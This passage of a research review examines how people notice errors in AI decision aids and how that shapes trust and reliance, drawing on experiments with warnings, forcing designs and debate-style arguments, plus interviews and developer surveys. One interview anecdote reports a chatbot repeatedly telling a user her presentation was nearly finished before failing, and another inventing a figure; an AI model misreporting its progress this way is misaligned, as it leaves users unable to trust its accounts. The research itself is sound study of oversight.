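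The same errors thus had different effects on people who could and couldn't recognise them, as one would expect if noticing errors lowers trust. This isn't proof, because the researchers couldn't assign expertise at random, and experts may also hold a system to higher standards or need it less. The result on early errors is still useful evidence about experts, because the order was random. An expert may trust the system less than a novice does at the end of a session partly because the expert noticed a run of errors at the start and never fully regained trust.

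Without feedback, even an expert can only compare the aid's answers with her own. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) report three randomised experiments on how people judge a model in this situation. When participants had no information about the model's performance, they relied on it more if it agreed with them when they were confident in their own answers. This effect changed once they learned the model's overall accuracy.

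Confident cases are the sensible ones to use, as a rearranged form of Pescetelli and Yeung's formula shows. If a is the user's accuracy and b the model's, the share of cases on which they agree is

(1 − a) + (2a − 1)b.

The factor 2a − 1 determines how much a user can learn about the model from how often she agrees with it. On cases that she gets right 95% of the time, the factor is 0.9. She will agree with a model that is 80% accurate in 77% of these cases and with one that is 60% accurate in 59%, so she can tell the two apart after a moderate number of cases. On cases that she gets right only 55% of the time, the factor is 0.1, and she will agree with the two models in 53% and 51% of cases. She would need thousands of cases to notice that difference.

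The method fails if her confidence is misplaced. If she is right in only 40% of the cases she feels sure about, the factor becomes −0.2, and a more accurate model will agree with her less often. In these cases, about 60% of its correct answers will look like errors to her. She will lose trust for the same reason as a user who catches real errors, although the mistakes are her own.

Experiments with immediate feedback therefore test what happens when people learn of an error, not when they only suspect one. A suspicion may have a weaker effect because the user can doubt herself, or a stronger one because nobody tells her when it was unfounded.

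### Trust in one recommendation and trust in the aid

A user who spots an error can lose trust in that piece of advice, in the aid as a whole, or in both. A questionnaire at the end of a task measures only her trust in the aid as a whole. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) instead asked participants to rate every recommendation. The 59 nurses and nine physicians each read 21 invented patient cases, which came with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model.

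Ten of the 21 recommendations were correct and 11 were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each one, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted it, how transparent it was and how likely they were to act on it. The trust score was the average of the three ratings. Participants learned whether the recommendation was correct only after rating it, and they gained or lost ten points depending on their decision.

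Participants' trust scores were 0.77 points lower for wrong recommendations than for correct ones, after adjusting for other differences. Participants gave these scores before any feedback on the case, so on average they could sense that something was wrong. In both series, the first four recommendations were correct and the fifth was wrong. In one series, average trust fell from 5.38 on the fourth case to 3.56 on the fifth, before anyone had told participants that the aid could fail on these cases.

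They nevertheless accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748). They rejected about 16% of the correct ones, although this figure includes some cases where time ran out before they answered. Overall, about 66% of their decisions were right, compared with 52% for someone who rejected everything, so the participants had some ability to tell correct recommendations from wrong ones, but not much.

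The averages don't show that people noticed errors and followed the advice anyway, as Choudhury and colleagues acknowledge. Participants rejected 50% of wrong recommendations and 16% of correct ones, a difference of about 34 percentage points. If they scored every rejected recommendation 2.3 points lower than every accepted one, this alone would produce a gap of 0.77 points between the average scores for correct and wrong recommendations. The people who accepted wrong advice would then have trusted it as much as correct advice. Comparing the scores of accepted wrong recommendations with those of accepted correct ones would show which explanation is right.

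The study's closest measure of users' opinion of the aid is how their trust changed over the 21 cases. The aid was wrong more than half the time and users were told about every error, so trust should have fallen. Trust scores fell by 0.056 points per case in the first of the two series, or about 1.1 points from start to finish, but did not fall in the second.

Participants were randomly assigned to a series, but the series contained different cases. The order of correct and wrong recommendations also differed after the eighth case, and only the second series had a time limit, of 45 seconds per case. Participants in the second series also happened to be more experienced, with 74% reporting more than ten years in their field, compared with 38% in the first. Any of these differences could have affected the trend.

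Participants' trust fell, but their decisions didn't improve. They accepted 185 wrong recommendations in the series where trust fell and 189 in the other. The comparison is rough because the cases differed, but it suggests that users can become warier of an aid without getting better at rejecting its errors. Freel and colleagues cite similar evidence from older automation research, an experiment in which people kept relying on an automated engine monitor after a simulated catastrophic failure.

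Experience seemed to help people tell correct recommendations from wrong ones. Among participants with more than ten years in their field, the gap in trust between the two was 0.70 points wider than among the rest. This result was exploratory and came from a small pilot study that the researchers had not preregistered, but it agrees with what Nourani and colleagues found among experts.

### Errors in the steps before a recommendation

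An aid may also give a correct recommendation for partly wrong reasons. Here too, on a smaller scale, the question is whether the user lowers her trust in only the faulty step or in the whole recommendation.

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) examines a type of model that first looks for features people can understand and then bases its answer on them. In one of two tasks, the model decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. It checked for six features, such as a striped chest or a white throat, and displayed which ones it had found. Some participants could only look at this list, while others could switch a feature on or off and see whether the model's answer changed.

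The researchers then tested whether, when the model named the right species, participants were less likely to give that answer if the model had got more of the six features wrong. It never got more than two wrong on these photographs. Among people who could only look, each wrong feature multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.72, enough to lower accuracy from the group's average of 90% on such photographs to about 87%. But among people who could edit the features, each wrong feature raised the odds slightly, multiplying them by 1.21.

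Neither relation was statistically significant on its own. The 95% interval for the first group runs from 0.32 to 1.59, so the data are consistent with a strong negative effect, a positive effect or no effect. Only the difference between the groups was significant (p = .042), and that analysis was exploratory.

The difference between the groups is still more informative than the relation in either group alone. The model may misread features in photographs that are hard for people too, which would make participants less accurate even if they ignored the list. But both groups saw photographs from the same set, so this shouldn't produce a difference between them. Editing may have let one group treat a wrong feature as an isolated error. Unlike the other group, they could correct the throat colour, see that the answer stayed the same and feel reassured enough to accept it.

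If the result holds up, noticing an error in a detail can lead users to reject a correct answer. Park and colleagues' participants seem to have behaved differently, agreeing with a verdict about as often whether or not they had flagged its reasoning. However, they could rely on their own moral views, while few people know much about sparrows.

Trust ratings followed a different pattern from behaviour. On a trust questionnaire of eight statements, people who could edit the features didn't differ significantly from the others. About a third of them never changed a feature. When Bogani and colleagues excluded these people, ratings differed on one statement, that the system can do the task better than a novice. The median was 4 out of 7 for people who had changed features and 5 for people who had seen only the model's answer. The email task produced a similar difference.

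Many participants were catching errors, since they changed a feature about 33% of the time when the model had got it wrong and 5% of the time when it was right. Those who used the editing function thought less of the system's ability, which resembles the pattern in the correlational studies. But participants chose whether to edit, and those who doubted the system from the start may have been more likely to do so.

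### Robots that people like more when they err

The clearest evidence that errors don't always lower ratings comes from social robots. In *To Err Is Robot*, Mirnig, Stollnberger and colleagues (2017) had people talk to a small humanoid robot that asked them questions and then gave them tasks with Lego bricks. The researchers programmed the robot to make mistakes with some participants and to work perfectly with others. People liked the faulty robot significantly more, even though they had recognised its mistakes.

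The two groups didn't differ significantly in how intelligent or human-like they rated the robot. The questionnaire also measured liking but not trust, so the study can't show that errors made people trust the robot more. Rossi and colleagues, whom Freel and colleagues cite, found that trust in a companion robot fell most after errors with severe consequences.

A clumsy robot may be charming for the same reason that a capable person can seem more likeable after spilling coffee. It mattered little whether the participants followed the robot's instructions, and a mistake gave them something to laugh about. Someone who relies on an aid to read a scan has less reason to find its mistakes charming. Ratings of how much people like or enjoy using an aid may therefore stay the same when they notice errors, or even rise because of them, so researchers shouldn't treat these ratings as a measure of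 trust.

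## Experiments that change expectations or make users check

Seeing an aid's errors usually lowers people's trust in it. If trust also makes people careless, lowering it in advance, or making them check whatever they think of the aid, should help them catch more errors. Researchers have tried warnings, sceptical instructions, practice with failures, and interfaces that delay or withhold the advice. Some of these methods make people less likely to accept wrong advice, but the effects are inconsistent, and several also lead people to reject correct advice. Trust ratings often change little, and a fall in trust doesn't always change what people do.

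### Warnings before an easy task

In their 2026 experiments, Vicente and Matute tested whether a short message before the tissue task would protect people from the aid's wrong labels. The first experiment compared the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" messages with no figure. The two messages mean the same thing, and both round the aid's true error and accuracy rates.

The "20% wrong" group accepted 13% of the wrong labels, the "80% correct" group 20% and the uninformed group 29%, but only one of these differences was statistically reliable. The researchers split the ten wrong labels into two blocks of five. In the second block, the "20% wrong" group accepted significantly fewer than the uninformed group, which was by then accepting more wrong labels than at the start. The "20% wrong" group was still about as careful as before, so the message seems to have stopped people's attention from slipping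 as they got used to the aid.

Vicente and Matute conclude that users should hear about an aid's error rate rather than its accuracy. But the groups given these two figures differed by only seven points, with a rough 95% interval from −5 to 19 calculated from the published standard deviations, so the wording may not matter. They also cite experiments by Kim and Song in which the two wordings had the same effect: people who saw either figure trusted the AI less and accepted less of its advice than people who saw neither.

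In the second experiment, some participants read a general warning, without a number, that AI systems are not infallible and "can also be biased and make erroneous recommendations". They accepted about 17% of the wrong labels, while participants who didn't read it accepted about 30%, a significant difference. In the third experiment, the same warning made almost no difference while the aid was on (32% against 35%). A group that had read the warning but worked without the aid misclassified only 4% of the same samples.

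These two results differ less than they appear to, because their intervals overlap. The rough 95% interval for how much the warning lowered acceptance is 3 to 22 points in the second experiment and −9 to 15 in the third. Averaging the two, with more weight on the more precise result, suggests that the warning lowers acceptance by about nine points (interval 1 to 16). A general warning probably helps, but less than the second experiment alone would suggest.

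The warning may also affect what people do after they stop using the aid. In the third experiment, participants went on to classify more samples without the aid. They misclassified 15% of the critical samples if they had read the warning and 24% if they hadn't, compared with 6% for people who had never used the aid. Vicente and Matute infer that the warning kept people from learning the aid's mistake, because the warned group no longer differed significantly from the people who had never used it. But it didn't differ significantly from the unwarned group either.

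The warnings do not seem to have made people reject good advice. In the first experiment, all three groups misclassified between 5% and 7% of the hardest samples with correct labels. In the third, participants misclassified 5% with the warning and 3% without it. People working alone misclassified 13% of those samples, so the warned participants were still using the aid where it helped.

The ratings are less informative. In the third experiment, trust in health AI was almost the same with and without the warning, but acceptance also hardly changed, so there was little reason to expect ratings to change. Ratings from the first two experiments would be more useful because the warnings had a clearer effect there, but Vicente and Matute don't report helpfulness or trust ratings by group for either. They report that 93% of warned participants in the second experiment said they had noticed errors,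 compared with 82% of unwarned participants. This is consistent with better detection, but people who have just read that AI makes errors may also be more willing to say they saw some.

### A sceptical instruction in harder tasks

In the tissue task, anyone who looks carefully can see that a label is wrong, so a reminder to look can be enough. A reminder may do less for people who can't judge the advice. Peters and Scharlau (2025, *Interacting with fallible AI*) tested an instruction encouraging scepticism in two harder tasks. Some participants sorted geometric shapes into two types by a rule they had to work out from examples. Others judged whether pictures of faces and objects were real photographs or AI-generated.

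The 131 participants first classified 216 images alone. In a second session, they classified them again with labels from a simulated AI. The labels were about 90% accurate for the first 72 images, then about 75%, 60% and 45% accurate in three blocks of 24, and 90% accurate again for the last 72.

All participants read that the AI was very good at the task but could still make errors, and that they should use it. One group also read that some errors might be obvious to people, that intuition was a useful guide to the others, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. The experiment therefore compared a mild warning with a stronger one. Vicente and Matute compared a warning with no warning, which may be one reason they found a larger effect.

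Peters and Scharlau analysed the answers with signal detection theory, which separates people's ability to tell two categories apart from their general leaning towards one answer. Suppose a person calls a share H of the fake pictures "fake" and a share F of the real ones "fake". Her sensitivity is

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. If she calls 80% of the fakes and 20% of the photographs fake, d′ is 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68. Someone who says "fake" more freely, for 90% of the fakes and 35% of the photographs, has almost the same d′ (1.67). The first person has no leaning towards either answer and the second leans towards "fake", but they are about equally good at telling the pictures apart.

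The researchers subtracted each person's d′ without advice from their d′ with advice, separately for images with correct labels and images with wrong labels. A person who could always tell good advice from bad would gain from the correct labels and lose nothing from the wrong ones.

| | Neutral instruction | Sceptical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted | 46.0% | 44.2% |
| Correct advice rejected | 14.1% | 14.9% |
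| Change in d′ when the advice was correct | +1.5 | +1.4 |
| Change in d′ when the advice was wrong | −0.68 | −0.64 |

The sceptical instruction made people benefit slightly less from correct advice (the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero) and didn't reliably protect them from wrong advice. Overall, performance improved by 0.85 with the AI in the group given this instruction, compared with 0.89 in the neutral group. The instruction seemed to help in only one of the four versions of the experiment, the one in which people sorted forms in the laboratory.

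The difficulty of the tasks may explain this. Without advice, participants had an average d′ of 0.95, which corresponds to about 68% correct answers for someone who favors neither answer. A person at that level who trusts her intuition over an AI that is right 90% of the time will often replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

The timing of the message could matter too. Peters and Scharlau cite a study by Bo and colleagues in which a disclaimer did reduce over-reliance on a language model. That disclaimer stayed visible throughout the interaction, whereas Peters and Scharlau showed theirs only at the start.

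### Trust that falls without a change in behaviour

Participants in the same experiment also rated their trust and distrust five times on scales from 1 to 7. Peters and Scharlau report that trust fell and distrust rose once the labels had become much worse, and that neither returned to its earlier level when the labels improved. The small decline from 90% to 75% accuracy had no clear effect. Participants evidently didn't notice that the advice was getting worse until after many errors.

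The article is inconsistent about the direction of these changes. The abstract says that trust rose, and the signs of the published regression coefficients, read with the weights listed beside them, also indicate a rise. The results and discussion sections both describe a fall. A summary from TRR 318, the research programme at Paderborn University to which the study belongs, also describes a fall and quotes Peters as saying that participants "trusted the AI less and less". A fall is also far more plausible, though worth checking against the public data.

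Even if trust fell, people didn't use the advice any better. Their d′ was about 2.0 before the bad phase, between 1.3 and 1.4 during it, and 2.0 again afterwards. This counts against the simple idea that lower trust leads to more checking and so to fewer missed errors. Trust may have fallen too little to matter, or participants may have checked more without being able to tell which labels were wrong.

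Individual differences did follow the usual pattern, in that people who reported more trust lost more from wrong advice (a correlation of −.39 with the change in d′), but they also gained more from correct advice (.38). Trust in these tasks seems to have gone with a general readiness to follow the AI. It had only a weak negative correlation with overall performance with advice (−.21).

### Practice with an aid's failures

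Failures may teach people more during training, when they can learn what a failure looks like. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people supervise a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. Some participants saw the aid fail during training. The researchers then recorded how much of the available information each person looked up to verify the aid's diagnoses.

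People who had experienced failures checked more of this information afterwards. Participants who followed a wrong diagnosis also tended to check little. Unlike the measures in most of the studies above, recording what people look up shows whether they verified the advice, even when it was correct. But with only 24 participants, the experiment can't give a precise estimate of how much such training reduces acceptance of wrong advice.

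The bad phase in Peters and Scharlau's experiment also exposed people to failures, but it did not change their later performance. Experience of failure may be useful mainly where people have something to check. Operators of a process can look up readings to test a diagnosis, whereas someone judging whether a face is real has only the picture.

Early failures can also make people rely too little on an aid, as Vicente and Matute point out. They cite studies in which people who saw an AI fail from the beginning followed its advice less. In Nourani and colleagues' study, for example, experts who saw an image classifier's errors early trusted it less for the whole session.

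### Interfaces that make people think before they accept advice

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that interrupts quick, habitual decisions and makes a person think about the case. Doctors use checklists and pauses before a diagnosis for this purpose. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) built three such features into an AI aid and tested them with 199 people.

Participants saw a picture of a meal and had to reduce the meal's carbohydrates. They first chose one of about ten listed ingredients to remove, then a replacement with a similar flavour from a second list. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals. In the others, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing one that contained few carbohydrates.

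Two ordinary designs displayed the AI's suggestion immediately, with figures for carbohydrates and flavour as an explanation. One of them also stated the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The three forcing designs gave the same suggestion and explanation, but not straight away:

- In the "on demand" design, people saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- In the "update" design, they made their own decision first and could change it after seeing the suggestion.
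- In the "wait" design, they saw a message for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image.

Each design gives people a chance to form their own opinion, but only the "update" design guarantees that they do, because with the other two someone can click the button at once or look away for half a minute. Even so, the three designs didn't differ significantly from one another on any measure. The researchers' main analysis compared the forcing designs as a group with the ordinary designs as a group.

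The table shows the first choice, which ingredient to remove, in the meals where the AI was wrong.

| First choice when the AI was wrong | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| The AI's wrong ingredient | does not apply | 64% | 48% |
| Another wrong ingredient | does not apply | 27% | 26% |

The forcing designs reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 16 percentage points and more than tripled the share of correct choices, but people who never saw the AI's suggestion still did much better. For the complete decision, which included finding the best replacement, acceptance of wrong advice fell only from 30% to 26%, and the difference was not significant.

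People did no better over the whole task, either. They chose the right ingredient to remove in 56% of all meals with ordinary designs and 57% with forcing designs. If they caught more errors with forcing designs but scored about the same overall, they must have done worse on the meals where the AI was right. The AI was right in three quarters of the meals, so these figures imply that people failed to choose the right ingredient, and so rejected correct advice, in about 28% of those meals with ordinary designs and 33% with forcing designs.

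That loss matters more as an aid gets better. Forcing raised correct choices by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered them by about five when it was right. If p is the AI's accuracy and these effects stay the same, the overall change is

19(1 − p) − 5p,

which is zero when p is about 79%. With a more accurate AI, the same interface would lower the share of correct decisions. It could still be worth using if accepting wrong advice does more harm than rejecting good advice. A false alarm that leads to a second scan, for instance, may be much less serious than a missed tumour.

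### How people rated the forcing designs

After each block of 13 meals, participants rated statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). They found the forcing designs more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 against 2.64), a significant difference. Trust in the AI's suggestions averaged 3.72 with the forcing designs and 3.91 with the ordinary ones, and the wish to use the system frequently averaged 3.62 and 3.78, respectively. Neither difference was significant. Participants preferred either kind of design to having no AI, which they rated at 3.13.

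Buçinca and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, because people gave the worst ratings to the designs that protected them best. The comparison between the two kinds of design supports this only for ratings of complexity.

Their correlations provide better evidence. People who trusted the AI more, or liked the system more, made fewer correct decisions when it was wrong. Higher trust also correlated with accepting the wrong ingredient more often, but not significantly with accepting the right one. So in this task, unlike in Peters and Scharlau's, people who trusted the AI more followed more bad advice without clearly following more good advice.

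However, the correlations combine ratings from different designs. A forcing design could have lowered both trust and acceptance of wrong advice, which would produce part of the correlation even if trusting and distrustful users of the same design caught errors equally often. Participants also gave the ratings after the block, as in the tissue task, so missing errors may have raised their trust.

The researchers then split participants in half by need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys thinking things through. In the higher-scoring half, the forcing designs significantly lowered both acceptance of the wrong ingredient, from 77% to 57%, and trust, from 3.89 to 3.56. In the lower-scoring half, acceptance fell from 50% to 37%, which was not significant, and trust stayed at 3.93.

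Both groups caught more errors. The share of correct first choices rose from 8% to 29% among people who like mental effort and from 9% to 26% among those who don't. But trust in the AI fell only in the first group. Acceptance also clearly fell only in that group, so the acceptance results alone would suggest that catching errors lowers trust.

Irritation could also explain the lower trust. People who enjoy thinking liked the forcing designs less, and they might have thought about the meal anyway and resented having to wait or click. An experiment could separate the two explanations by adding the same delays to an aid that makes no errors. If trust fell just as much, caught errors would not be the reason.

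### Arguments for both answers

Another way to prompt scrutiny is to show people the case against the AI's answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Confirmation bias* with 192 people, who each answered four two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Participants could talk to a GPT-3.5 model for as long as they liked, and half first read arguments the model had written for both answers. The model's own answer was right for three of the four questions.

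People in both groups moved towards the model's answer, but those who had read both arguments moved less. On average, the conversation multiplied the odds people gave to the model's answer by about three if they had read the arguments and by five if they had not. A person who began at 50% would have ended at about 75% with the arguments and 83% without them.

When the model was wrong, people who had read both arguments were right more often than those who had not, though the researchers had not planned this comparison. When the model was right, they found no corresponding drop in accuracy. But the gain was too small to produce a significant difference in overall accuracy, which was 73% with the arguments and 69% without. Following the model every time would have given 75%.

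The wording of a single explanation may have a similar but weaker effect, since Park and colleagues' participants flagged fewer errors in explanations with a confident tone. Arguments for both sides have a stronger effect because they give readers something specific to check the AI's answer against.

### Research that makes people surer of wrong answers

The loop between trust and missed errors assumes that people who check the advice usually discover its errors. Recchia and colleagues' second study tested this by giving participants much more time. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions in the same four areas over several weeks. For each question, participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct, read an answer and argument from a GPT-4 model, and estimated the probabilities again. They then searched the internet for about 20 minutes before giving a final estimate.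 They knew that the model was usually but not always right, and it was right on 75% of the questions.

On average, 20 minutes of research made people more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they had noticed some difference.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. They suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims. This is plausible for a long argument, where most statements may be true even if the conclusion is false. A reader could honestly check four true statements, never reach the false one, and still be misled.

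Half of the participants also received a list of questions to research, written by the same model. The list didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without. It made people less inclined to move towards the model's answer when that answer was right, but not when it was wrong. Peters and Scharlau's sceptical instruction similarly reduced the benefit of good advice without protecting people from bad advice.

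The quality of the list may have been the problem, since experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested questions would help a non-expert's research. The first 67 participants did significantly worse with the list than without it. The researchers then changed the instructions and offered a $15 bonus for each correct answer, and the remaining 39 participants did equally well with or without the list. Even with the bonus, doing research raised people's confidence in the model's wrong answers.

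Ten other people answered the same questions by searching the internet without seeing the model's answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more, with a standard deviation of 12 points, compared with four for people who saw the model's answers without the list. Two of the ten scored about 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main experiment. The scores of people who saw the model's answers clustered just below its own 75%, as would be expected if most of them usually ended up with its answer. The comparison group is too small to show that people research better without advice, but its results are consistent with Buçinca and colleagues' finding that people who hadn't seen a wrong suggestion did best.

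The study measured confidence in particular answers, not trust in the model as a whole. Still, a user who becomes more confident in the answers she checks, whether right or wrong, will probably think better of the aid. She may then rate it highly because she checked its answers, though high ratings are usually assumed to be a sign of carelessness.

### Support that depends on the user's current trust

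Most of these methods treat every user and every case alike, so they slow down or worry people who were already careful. Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments instead adjusted the support to the trust rating that users gave after each case. Users saw reasons in favour of the AI's answer when their trust was low, and reasons why the answer might be wrong when their trust was high.

The method addresses both kinds of mistake. Doctors accepted more wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, as described above. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of the correct diagnoses that differed from their own, compared with 40% otherwise. A warning can only help doctors reject wrong diagnoses, and it may lead them to reject more correct ones too.

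Across the science questions and the diagnoses, the adapted explanations reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved decision accuracy by up to 20%. These are the best results from several settings, so typical gains are smaller. Inappropriate reliance here means accepting wrong advice or rejecting correct advice when the user's first answer differed from the AI's. Pauses also reduced acceptance of wrong advice, but they didn't stop people from rejecting correct advice. This makes sense because a ten-second wait gives a distrustful user no new reason to believe the AI.

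These results suggest that people can catch more errors without trusting the aid less in general, if they are more careful when they feel most confident in it. Those moments are hard to identify, because few people would rate their trust after every case at work. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from users' behaviour instead, but none of their methods was accurate enough to identify when trust was very high or very low.

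### What each method gains and costs

The table compares results with and without each method. The baselines differ because the tasks differ, so the figures show the direction and rough size of each effect but can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Wrong advice accepted | Correct advice rejected | Extra time | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "20% wrong" message (Vicente and Matute, Experiment 1) | 29% to 13% | No clear change | One sentence to read | Estimated error rate up from 22% to 27% |
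| General warning (Experiment 2) | About 30% to 17% | No clear change | Two sentences to read | More people said they noticed errors |
| General warning (Experiment 3) | 35% to 32% | No clear change | Two sentences to read | Trust in health AI 6.31 to 6.24 out of 9 |
| Sceptical instruction (Peters and Scharlau) | 46% to 44% | 14% to 15% | A short text to read | No clear difference in trust |
| Forcing designs (Buçinca and colleagues) | 64% to 48% for the first choice | About 28% to 33%, calculated from the published averages | Up to 30 seconds per case | Trust 3.91 to 3.72 out of 5, not significant; system seemed more complex |
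| Arguments for both answers (Recchia and colleagues) | More correct answers when the AI was wrong | No loss found | Two arguments to read per case | Confidence in the AI's answer rose less |
| Support adapted to trust (Srinivasan and Thomason) | Both kinds of mistake together down by up to 38% | Included in the figure on the left | An explanation to read at times of high or low trust | Users must rate their trust after every case |

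The warnings required almost no resources and had no visible downside in the tissue task. In harder tasks, prompts to be careful tended to reduce the use of good advice too, probably because people couldn't tell which advice to doubt. Giving staff a way to check the AI's answer, such as a reading to look up or an argument against it, may therefore help them catch more errors than telling them to be sceptical.

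None of the experiments shows a large fall in ratings. The clearest fall was a third of a point out of five, among people who enjoy mental effort, and it may partly reflect irritation with the interface. Developers who judge their product by user ratings still have some reason to avoid forcing designs, since people found them more complex and didn't become more accurate overall. But a developer who looked only at ratings would not learn that users had begun to catch three times as many errors.

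### What the EU AI Act asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human supervision of high-risk AI systems to reduce the dangers they pose to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. According to Vicente and Matute, developers must design these systems so that the person in charge can understand their strengths and limitations, interpret their output correctly and override it. Under the article, that person should also remain aware of people's tendency to rely too much on AI.

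Awareness is the easiest of these requirements to meet and may be the least useful. In the third experiment of 2026, participants had read that AI makes errors and 85% said they had noticed some, yet they accepted almost a third of the wrong labels in a task they could have done nearly perfectly alone. A similar warning to hospital doctors could have little effect on how many errors they catch. Vicente and Matute point out that current laws don't specify what counts as adequate supervision or what skills overseers need.

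Article 14 does not apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, an amending law postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Regulators and developers could use the delay to test oversight by inserting cases with known errors and counting how many the overseers catch.

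## Interviews, surveys and user ratings from everyday use

In the experiments, researchers chose the aid and usually knew which of its recommendations were wrong. In everyday use, people choose their own tools, can stop using them and often never learn the right answer. Interviews and surveys show that many people notice errors, doubt the accuracy of AI and still find it helpful. But they rarely measure how many errors people miss, so they can't show whether people who miss more errors trust AI more.

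### Chatbot users who carry on after serious errors

Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore between April and July 2025. The main participants all used a chatbot every day, in most cases ChatGPT. They first recorded short videos about three noteworthy experiences with AI, good or bad. The researchers then interviewed them for about two hours at home or at work, and many went through their recent chats with the interviewer. Four participants in each city gave another interview alongside a friend or relative, who could contradict their account.

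Participants most often reported that AI had increased their ability to act on their own goals, which Beacock and colleagues call agency. People who felt this gain hardly changed their use of AI after an error, even a serious one. For example, a business owner called Rhonda asked a chatbot to make a presentation for investors. It replied several times that the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, so she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using AI because it had helped her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult.

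Sal, a medical student, noticed only after a long exchange that a chatbot had invented a key figure in its investment advice. This didn't make him more cautious. "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place," he said. He might rate the chatbot low for accuracy but high for helpfulness on a questionnaire. Teddy, a salesman, explained such an attitude by saying that he accepts a small chance of a wrong answer if he thinks a mistake would do little harm.

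Beacock and colleagues conclude that theories based on trust may no longer be enough to explain how people use chatbots. But Lee and See had already separated trust from reliance and listed other influences on reliance, such as workload. The interviews fit Lee and See's account if perceived helpfulness is added to the list, but they are evidence against the simpler idea that people use an aid only as long as they believe it is accurate.

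Some participants blamed themselves when a chatbot didn't help. Lila kept revising AI drafts of her work emails, then berated herself for wasting time, because she believed that whatever ChatGPT wrote was much better than her own writing. Users who blame themselves for a failure have no reason to rate the chatbot lower. More confident users tended to give up or change tools. When ChatGPT got stuck on one of Teddy's tasks, he switched to DeepSeek. A survey question about "AI" in general would not detect his loss of patience with ChatGPT, because he kept using AI.

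These stories include only errors that participants eventually discovered, and the researchers could not count the rest. They also recruited daily users, so anyone who had stopped using chatbots after a bad mistake could not be a main participant. The study therefore shows that some people keep using chatbots after serious errors, but not how common this is. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, employed some of the researchers and helped fund the work, which is another reason for an independent replication.

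### Developer surveys

Programmers have more chances than most people to discover an AI's mistakes, because faulty code often fails when they run it. The *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, collected 30,903 responses, and 14,304 people answered a question about how much they trusted "the output from AI tools or AI agents" in their work.

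| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Not sure, or I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the first four rows and reports that 87% of respondents have some trust in AI's output, compared with 31% in 2025. This comparison is misleading because the answer options changed. In 2025, respondents chose between degrees of trust and distrust, so someone who trusts AI only with low-risk tasks might have chosen "somewhat distrust" then but counts as trusting now.

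The most popular answer in 2026, trusting output that is easy to verify, is also partly about error detection, because programmers who choose it are relying on their own ability to catch mistakes. The question doesn't cover how often they check or what they have found.

The 2025 survey, with about 49,000 responses, covered both errors and trust. According to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), 66% of respondents had a problem with AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite", and 45.2% said that debugging AI-generated code took more time. 46% distrusted the accuracy of AI tools, and 33% trusted it. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) instead gives 45% for almost-right solutions and 66% for extra time spent fixing them. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* matches ADTmag, so Stack Overflow's post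 has probably swapped the two figures.

The same post blames these complaints for a fall in trust from 40% to 29%, but the survey can't show this. Stack Overflow first asked about frustrations with AI in 2025, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. The trust question had also gained a neutral option, which redistributed the answers, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). Some people who would previously have said they trusted AI may have chosen that option instead.

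The totals also don't show whether the people who complained about errors were the ones who distrusted AI. If 66% of a group complain and 46% distrust AI, anywhere from 12% to 46% could do both. With a 12% overlap, 18% of those who complain distrust AI, compared with everyone who doesn't complain. With a 46% overlap, 70% of those who complain distrust AI, compared with none of the others. The published percentages are therefore consistent with a strong relation in either direction, or with none.

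Stack Overflow publishes the individual answers to its surveys, so a researcher could compare the two groups. However, a complaint is only a rough measure of error detection, because people who didn't complain may have encountered no errors, missed them all, or found them too trivial to mention.

### Overlaps between errors, trust and helpfulness

Atlassian, which makes software for development teams, surveyed 1,155 developers in 2026. IT Masters Mag's *Atlassian* reports that 87% said AI helped them deliver work faster and 65% said they spent time correcting its output. If everyone answered both questions, at least 52% must have said both, which means they noticed errors and still found AI helpful, like the chatbot users in the interviews.

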